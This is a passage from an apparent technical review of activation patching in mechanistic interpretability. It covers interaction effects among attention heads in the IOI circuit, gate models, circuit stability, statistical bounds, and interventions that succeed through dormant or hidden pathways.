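Nothing in the corrupted prompt leads other heads to promote "Mary", so restoring head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575. On the clean prompt, other heads also promote "Mary", and later heads can compensate if head 9.9 stops doing so, so corrupting head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.294.

The pure indirect effect, 2.575, also depends on the rest of the network, which is processing the corrupted prompt. Despite its name, it is therefore no more the head's true contribution than 0.294 is. The two numbers measure the head's effect in different contexts, and the interaction measures how much that effect changes between them.

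### When interaction is large and when it vanishes

A component's output and its bypass add up in the residual stream, and everything after that point is a function Ψ of the sum. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

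Here H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It measures curvature, which is how much the slope of Ψ changes from place to place. This gives an upper bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

For example, suppose Ψ squares its input, the component changes from 0 to 1, and the bypass changes from 0 to 2. The four runs give 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the interaction is (9 − 4) − (1 − 0) = 4. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

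The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing each are additive, as they are when Ψ is linear over the parallelogram.

Similar prompts should therefore produce little interaction, because both changes are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the heads in a model twice, by noising and by denoising, and comparing the rankings:

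| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (years) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
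| Greater-than (years) | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, but most heads have effects close to zero, so the order of those heads means little. The low correlations may therefore overstate the disagreement about the heads that matter. An experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues supports the bound more directly. They gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads in GPT-2 small from the clean value to the corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

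The bound also explains why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads when they changed only "she" to "he", since the activations on the two prompts were close together.

Interaction is rare in some models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can interact only if some operation combines information from both, for example by comparing two counts. A method that performs well on these models has therefore barely been tested on the interaction that causes noising and denoising to disagree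 in GPT-2.

### Which heads each ranking misses

The table shows some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, with ranks out of 144 in brackets, from most helpful to most harmful. Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
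| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

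Noising places name movers and their closest substitutes too low in the ranking. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads as behaving like name movers, and these fall from ranks 4, 5, 6 and 12 to ranks 20, 15, 21 and 128. Keeping the top 26 heads, the number in the known circuit, would exclude only the one at rank 128, but keeping the top 14 would exclude all four.

Head 9.6 falls furthest, from second to 142nd, because corrupting it on the clean prompt *raises* the logit difference. Part of this fall comes from ranking heads by signed effect, since head 9.6 would be ninth if ranked by the size of the effect alone.

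Denoising has the opposite weakness. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. These heads help the model avoid the name that occurs twice, but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. Restoring their signal can at most change which of the prompt's three unrelated names the name movers attend to, and these usually include neither "Mary" nor "John". The corrupted prompt therefore makes the heads' pure indirect effect close to zero, however important they are on the clean prompt.

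Using a different corrupted prompt does not solve the problem. If the two names swap roles, interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost agree. But then none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. The original and swapped prompts both contain "Mary" and "John" and repeat one of them, so the induction heads carry much of the same information in both.

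The sign of the interaction largely follows the functional groups that Wang and colleagues found by hand. It is negative for the name movers and five of the eight backup name movers, and positive for the S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction, previous-token and negative name mover heads. These signs describe averages, however. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

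### Interaction within sets of components

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then use the scores to choose a set. The effect of the set also depends on how its members interact with one another. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define

cross-interaction = loss from corrupting both − loss from corrupting A − loss from corrupting B

They applied this to the early MLPs of GPT-2 small in the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction was

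1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216

Each MLP matters more when the other is missing, which suggests that their functions overlap. If one MLP only supplied input to the other, the cross-interaction would be negative, because ablating the first would leave the second with less to process. MLP 0 has this relationship with each of the next three MLPs.

Larger sets have a further term for each group of three or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million groups of two or more, so nobody can measure every term. A researcher can, however, treat two large sets as if they were two components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with the IOI circuit and the remaining 118 heads:

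| Heads corrupted | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, and the cross-interaction, calculated before rounding, is −2.52.

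Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. Their combined effect therefore switches from supporting the right name to supporting the wrong one.

The size of the losses fits this explanation. If the logit difference starts near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, losing 4.75 would leave "John" with the higher logit, while losing 3.68 would leave the two names' logits almost equal, as one would expect when no head carries information about either name.

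A common test of a circuit's *faithfulness*, or how well it reproduces the full model's behavior, is to corrupt everything outside the circuit and measure the loss, here 1.44. That loss includes both the individual effects of the 118 corrupted heads and the interactions among them, so a circuit's faithfulness score can differ from what the omitted heads' individual scores would predict.

### Pairs of heads in the IOI circuit

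Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured cross-interactions between particular heads and groups, because a head's interaction with its bypass does not identify which other heads are involved.

All 36 pairings of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads had a negative cross-interaction. The strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Corrupting head 5.5 normally reduces performance by 1.08, but by only 0.58 when head 8.6 is also corrupted. This fits the usual account of how the circuit works.

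The results for the backup heads were less expected. If these heads replace the name movers, their effects should grow when all three name movers are corrupted:

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Noising effect normally | Cross-interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | 0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.097 |
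| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers hardly change. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 change the most, and they normally attend to the two names differently from the name movers. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

This does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues. They chose the backups by their *direct* effects after the removal, and later heads can offset those effects. The two studies also used different replacement values, a mean in one and single corrupted prompts in the other. But the result shows that a negative interaction is weak evidence of redundancy with any particular group. All four heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions with their bypass, yet only head 10.6 clearly contributes more when the name movers are removed.

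The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Corrupting head 8.6 reduces the harm from head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62 and the harm from head 11.10 from 0.83 to 0.41. Head 10.7 also depends on the name movers and becomes slightly helpful, by 0.27, when they are corrupted. This agrees with the finding that head 10.7 suppresses whatever earlier heads predict.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

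Heimersheim and Nanda give a simpler explanation of why noising and denoising disagree. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one disrupts its output, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either input is enough (an OR gate), restoring one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. Noising therefore reveals both inputs of an AND gate, and denoising reveals both inputs of an OR gate. Their example of an AND gate is a head that depends on an earlier head, and their example of an OR gate is backup heads.

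Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute independently. They also build all three gates in a toy transformer with the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a slightly simplified version, A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and x is their sum:

| Gate | Output | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction | Cross-interaction |
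|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Interaction and cross-interaction have opposite signs in this table because the first compares how much A helps in two contexts, while the second measures the extra loss from corrupting both inputs. Readers need to know which one a paper reports to interpret the sign.

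Chen and colleagues use the gates to classify the connections in a circuit. They run a circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising. Connections found only with noising belong to AND gates, those found only with denoising belong to OR gates, and those found with both belong to ADDER gates.

The labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small and measuring the change in the model's predictions on the IOI task. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection did little damage. This last result is close to circular, since the method labels a connection OR when noising does not detect an effect from removing it. The comparisons between one and two removals are better evidence for the labels.

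The labels also fit much of what researchers already knew about the circuit. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, as when an induction head receives input from duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

A connection's label depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections will appear only there and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues keep the same number from each search, which reduced such errors in their tests, but a small change in score can still change the label of a connection near the cutoff.

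Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues support the gates as a first approximation. Head 9.9 is close to an OR gate, with a large denoising effect and a small noising effect, and heads 3.0 and 4.11 look like inputs to AND gates. However, turning on an input never lowers the output of any of the three gates, which conflicts with several results from the IOI circuit. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is present and do harm when it is absent. Head 11.2 does harm when the name movers are present and helps when they are absent. Describing these cases requires inputs that can oppose the answer.

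The sign of an interaction also does not identify the gate. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, which suggests an AND gate, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Without the S-inhibition heads, an induction head helps less and a negative name mover does less harm. So two heads can look alike when measured one at a time but interact differently with a third.

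### Searching for sets with a large joint effect

GPT-2 small has more than 700 trillion sets of ten heads, far too many to test one by one. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use gradient descent instead. Each component i gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal and counterfactual activations:

patched activation = (1 − mᵢ) · normal activation + mᵢ · counterfactual activation

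The algorithm adjusts all the mask values together to increase the joint effect. A penalty that grows during the search reduces the number of components and pushes each mask value toward 0 or 1. The search stops when few enough values remain above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. *Top-k* selection measures each component alone and takes the highest scores. *Greedy* selection adds one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the joint effect. These are the results for heads in GPT-2 medium on a gender-bias task:

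| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The gradient search was 229 times as fast as greedy selection and came close to its results. It beat top-k by only 6 percent for the smaller set and 14 percent for the larger one, so ranking heads individually worked fairly well here. On Llama-3.2-1B, top-k did better than the gradient search when choosing 10 percent of the heads (0.450 to 0.366). At 40 percent, top-k's result had fallen to 0.366, while the gradient search reached 2.449. Adding heads with high individual scores can therefore reduce a set's joint effect.

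For MLP neurons, the differences were many orders of magnitude larger. But the measure was again a ratio of probabilities, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the neurons interact.

The search returns a set but doesn't show why the set works, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best one. Because the search maximizes an effect in one direction, it would tend to leave out a head that lowers the total by opposing the others, even if that head were important to the mechanism. Such a set may be enough for editing a model, but explaining the model still requires measuring the interactions within the set.

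### What a single score per pair leaves out

Even a pair's interaction is not a fixed number, since it can depend on a third component. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the third input is 0, the interaction between the first two is

0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

If the third input is 1, the interaction is +2. The interaction averaged over both cases is zero, although the output depends entirely on the combination of inputs.

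*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses this function to show that standard pair scores either miss such an effect or spread it misleadingly over the pairs. The proof covers this function and others whose inputs have an effect only in groups of three or more, so it does not show that pair scores fail in every network.

They propose reporting three numbers for each component instead. Starting with a set of ablated components, one measures how much restoring a given component helps in every possible context, meaning every combination of the others:

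- **Unique contribution** is the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundancy** is the gain when the component is restored alone, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergy** is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the component is restored alone.

In the example with three inputs, each input has a synergy of ½ and no unique contribution or redundancy, because it improves the prediction only when the other two are present.

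Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. Restoring head 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.235 when the other nine were ablated, but raised it by 0.783 in the most favorable context. The head's synergy is the difference between these two effects, 1.018. Testing the head only on its own would make it look harmful.

For pairs, they report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context:

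| Pair of groups | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

A single signed score could summarize the first two rows but not the third, because name movers reinforce each other in some contexts and replace each other in others. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs within this group as mainly redundant, but their ten-head experiment shows more synergy than redundancy. Each number is the most extreme value among 256 contexts, so it does not show how the pair behaves in the intact model.

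Separating synergy from redundancy still leaves some relationships unclear. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, the negative name movers and S-inhibition heads had an average score (synergy minus redundancy) of −0.877, which they interpreted as redundancy. Redundancy normally means that one component can do another's work. The experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest instead that the S-inhibition heads help the model but also make the negative name movers more harmful. The gain from restoring both is then smaller than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, just as it would be if they were substitutes. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring each head's effect with and without the other.

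### Whether to remove or report interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against trying to remove interaction to give each component its own score. Denoising alone misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, and using very similar prompts hides the induction heads. Fully accounting for interaction would require testing too many combinations of components.

They also argue that interaction can be part of the mechanism, following *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which uses clownfish as one example. All clownfish are born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The female therefore exists because of the males, but she can produce offspring only with one of the remaining males. Because offspring require both the female and a male, the whole effect is interaction, and removing it would leave nothing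 to explain how clownfish reproduce. Induction head 5.5 is similar, with a pure indirect effect of 0.020 and an interaction of 1.062.

Acid reflux can damage the esophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer. Ikram and VanderWeele treat this damage as reversible, so it causes disease only while the reflux continues. This is an interaction between the reflux and the damage, and stopping the reflux helps even after the damage has occurred. Radiation damage that causes infertility is irreversible and has its effect even after the exposure ends. This is a pure indirect effect, so stopping the exposure after the damage has occurred does not help.

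The main objection to interpreting interactions in networks is that the IOI circuit is an unusually favorable case. Its functional groups were already known, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check the signs of the interactions against them. They acknowledge that interactions will be mixtures that are hard to interpret if a function is spread across many components. In an unfamiliar model, a large interaction is better used as a warning that a head's score depends on the context, and as a reason to test that head together with others.

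Reporting interaction for single components takes little compute. Noising and denoising every head in GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, compared with 144 for either one alone. Corrupting every pair of heads would take another 10,296 runs.

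## Checking an effect before relying on it

A measured effect depends on the prompts, replacement values and frozen components used in the experiment. Anyone who relies on it assumes that other prompts would give a similar effect, that the patched network produced its output through a mechanism the intact network also uses, and that the effect is relevant to their intended use. Each assumption can fail, and researchers have developed ways to test them.

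### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so estimating from gradients adds noise to effects that already vary.

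The average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√1000 times the mean, or about 1.6 percent of it. But if the effects follow a bell curve, about one prompt in six will show less than half the average effect. A paper should therefore report both the spread across prompts and the uncertainty of the average.

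Choosing a circuit from the scores adds more variation, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all. They ran a gradient-based circuit search on each dataset and compared the results with the Jaccard index:

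Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 16 of them score 16/24, or 0.67. They also compared circuits found on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases:

| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
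| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, since the search usually returned a single connection for that task.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. However, Llama's IOI circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model's output 66 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for circuits from new prompts. Circuits that reproduce the model so poorly may not describe its mechanism, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how stable the mechanism is.

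The circuit found can also depend on the search settings. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Their error rates were 19 and 20 percent, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. Their Jaccard index was 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.36 because the circuits differ in size.

However, the searches consistently draw from a small set of connections. Across 330 circuits found for the same task in GPT-2 small with many different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections appeared, 94 of them in at least 30 percent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 20 connections each would need to share at least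 18 to reach that minimum.

### Error bounds that allow for checking early

Researchers often watch results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow for this, because every look is another chance to be misled. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides bounds that remain valid however often someone checks. They apply to scores between 0 and 1, such as

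recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. The method sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean result gets the same score as one that matches it.

For a number of tests n that the researcher fixes in advance, the average score lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average, except with probability δ. With 2,000 tests and δ at 5 percent, this margin is 0.030. To allow for stopping at any time, one can divide the 5 percent among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, and the margin after 2,000 tests grows to 0.070.

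A different calculation gives a smaller margin when the scores vary little. For each candidate average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which it does. For IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin after 2,000 tests to about 0.005. With this method, 357 tests were enough to establish that a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 95 percent of the logit difference, while 2,000 were not enough with the simpler method.

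These bounds make the estimate reliable, but the score can still be a poor measure of the mechanism. Restoring just three name mover heads recovered 96 percent of the logit difference, because their clean outputs already contain the answer. Those three don't include the heads that determine which name to copy.

Bounds for a single component are also too narrow when someone tests many components and reports the best one. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of components tested. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this increases the fixed-sample margin from 0.030 to 0.047.

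How closely a reduced network matches the full one can depend heavily on the intervention used to compare them. One experiment reduced a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. The test replaced some of these units' activations with values from another image, in both the full and the reduced network. The two networks agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of replacement, but 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Anyone who calls the reduced network "faithful" should therefore specify which test it passed.

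### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also give the expected answer by putting the network in a state it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that this can happen even if every number in the patched activation is within its usual range. Suppose a model's activations fill a disk of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. The paper reports similar departures from normal activations when three common types of intervention are applied to language models.

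A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore it. It is harmful if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but influences the answer after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two normal states for each class. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each B state:

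| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B states into A, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which no normal state activates. Someone who looked only at the scores would count both as successes.

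As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between normal A states and checking whether the effect remains. In this network, both interventions fail the check, including the one that worked through unit 1, because both patched states move to the midpoint of the two A states, where the network's score is zero. A state between two normal ones is not necessarily normal, so failing this check does not prove that an effect came from a hidden pathway.

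### Dormant pathways

The risk is greater when researchers search for a direction in activation space instead of patching a whole component. If h is the current activation, h′ is the activation from another prompt and v is a direction of length 1, patching along v gives

patched activation = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed by combining two directions that have no effect separately. The paper's example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output does not depend on the first unit, and the second unit could change the output but is always zero. The network copies x through the third unit alone.

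Suppose x is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching the first or second unit separately doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction represented x, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch uses the first unit's information about the input to activate the second unit, which is a *dormant pathway* to the output.

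Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small. Patching along it reduced the IOI logit difference by 46.7 percent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the entire MLP raised it by 8 percent. When a part has a much larger effect than the whole, a dormant pathway is one possible explanation.

Another possible explanation for a direction having a larger effect than its whole component is that the model uses two directions that cancel each other out when they change together. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible, but they expect directions with this larger effect in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and they doubt that so many MLPs contain signals that cancel. The larger effect is still only a warning sign, because a direction they had validated by other means also had a larger effect than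 patching everything at its location.

Makelov et al. (2023) also tested directions by removing the part that the MLP's output weights ignore. If the effect shrank greatly, they took the direction to be an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a valid direction. In the copying network, patching the third unit gives the correct output of 5, but patching only the part of its direction that the output weights use gives 1.8.

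The result depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, and the illusory direction gives 2.6 when treated the same way. They write that rescaling, as the original code did, would make their objection stronger. With rescaling, both directions give the full 5. Under either method, the test fails to separate the real direction from the illusory one in this network, although it could still be informative in an MLP with many outputs.

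Wu and colleagues also question whether the IOI experiment found anything. Patching the directions in MLP layers produced the expected answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 percent of the time. The two papers disagree about which figure counts as success, but their figures are compatible, because a patch can roughly halve the logit difference without making the wrong name the more likely one.

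### Checking what happens downstream

Such disputes are hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways respond only to activations beyond the range found on any test prompt, so the models behave normally unless an intervention pushes activations outside that range. If an intervention works with the pathway on but fails with it off, it depended on the pathway.

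Measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did not identify patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance in every model, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway usually produced activations closer to normal than genuine successes did, perhaps because genuine successes often require a larger change.

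A test of later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while restricting every later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of activations was abnormal. Compensation can also distort this test, since later components may react to the restriction.

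Searching for a direction by gradient descent tended to find the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions it found relied mainly on those pathways. A direction's high success on the search objective is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, and none did when Liu and Chen patched the whole residual stream at one position. This is only partly reassuring, because the same criterion detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination of values was abnormal. Patching a single head also mixes information from two prompts at the patched position, which patching the whole residual stream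 there avoids.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Even an effect that comes from the normal mechanism may be the wrong guide to action. After using causal tracing to locate facts in the middle MLPs, Meng and colleagues edited facts by changing those MLPs' weights. Their *rank-one edit* changes a weight matrix W so that an activation h produces

W h + (k · h) u

The vector k matches the activation for a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", and u changes the output toward the new answer, such as "Rome". The edit can add this output whether or not W previously stored the tower's location, so a successful edit does not show where the model stored the original fact.

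Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not predict where editing a fact works best. Edits could succeed even in weights that did not appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, so an edit can also produce a new answer by activating a dormant pathway. Causal tracing may not identify the weights that allow this, because it measures which states restore the old answer.

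An edit that changes the answer to one prompt may also fail to do what its user wants. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, one by Cohen and colleagues and one by Zhong and colleagues, which found that changing one fact often leaves logically related facts unchanged. After the edit in the example, a model might name Rome as the tower's city but still name France as its country.

Mueller and colleagues recommend judging components chosen for editing mainly by how well the edit does its intended task, including how well the change generalizes. Retraining every weight might reliably change a fact the model has learned, but it could also change much else. Someone choosing a layer to edit should therefore try edits in several layers and compare the results on paraphrases, related facts and facts that should stay the same. Causal tracing can suggest which layers to try first.

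### Removal and recovery with the same heads

To check whether certain heads carry a signal, it helps to test both what happens without them and whether their activations can transfer the signal. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ran both tests on the same sets of heads. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, a varying mix of Bs and Cs. They measured how changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 affected Pythia-410M's preference between "various" and "successful". Neither word was a correct answer, so the experiment measured only the model's response to the symbols.

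For the removal test, they set the heads' outputs at the last position to zero. For the recovery test, they replaced them with their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs:

removal = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − shift caused by patching| / |count effect|

Suppose the count effect is 2. If ablation leaves 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching shifts the logit difference by 1.6, recovery is 0.8, and if it shifts it by 2.6, recovery is 0.7, since overshooting counts as an error. Li and colleagues averaged recovery over both directions of patching:

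| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Li and colleagues found that random heads scored below 0.08 on removal and on the one direction of recovery they tested for these heads. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected heads, so depth alone does not explain the difference in scores.

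Using both scores helps because each test has a weakness that the other can reveal. Ablation can reduce the count effect merely by disrupting the model, in which case we would not expect patching to reproduce the effect. Patching can shift the answer even when ablating the same heads would leave the count effect intact, perhaps because other heads act as backups. In both tests, the rest of the network still responds to the change, so high scores do not mean that the selected heads could do the task alone.

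The high scores also partly reflect selection, because Li and colleagues chose the heads to do well on both measures. They evaluated the heads on separate batches, but for the three fixed orders those batches repeated the same prompts. Keeping the heads fixed and changing the task gives stronger evidence. When the answer words changed to "cat" and "dog", removal scores averaged 0.38 and recovery scores 0.43. In a larger test of 1,024 combinations of answer words and symbol orders, only 6 percent reached both 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

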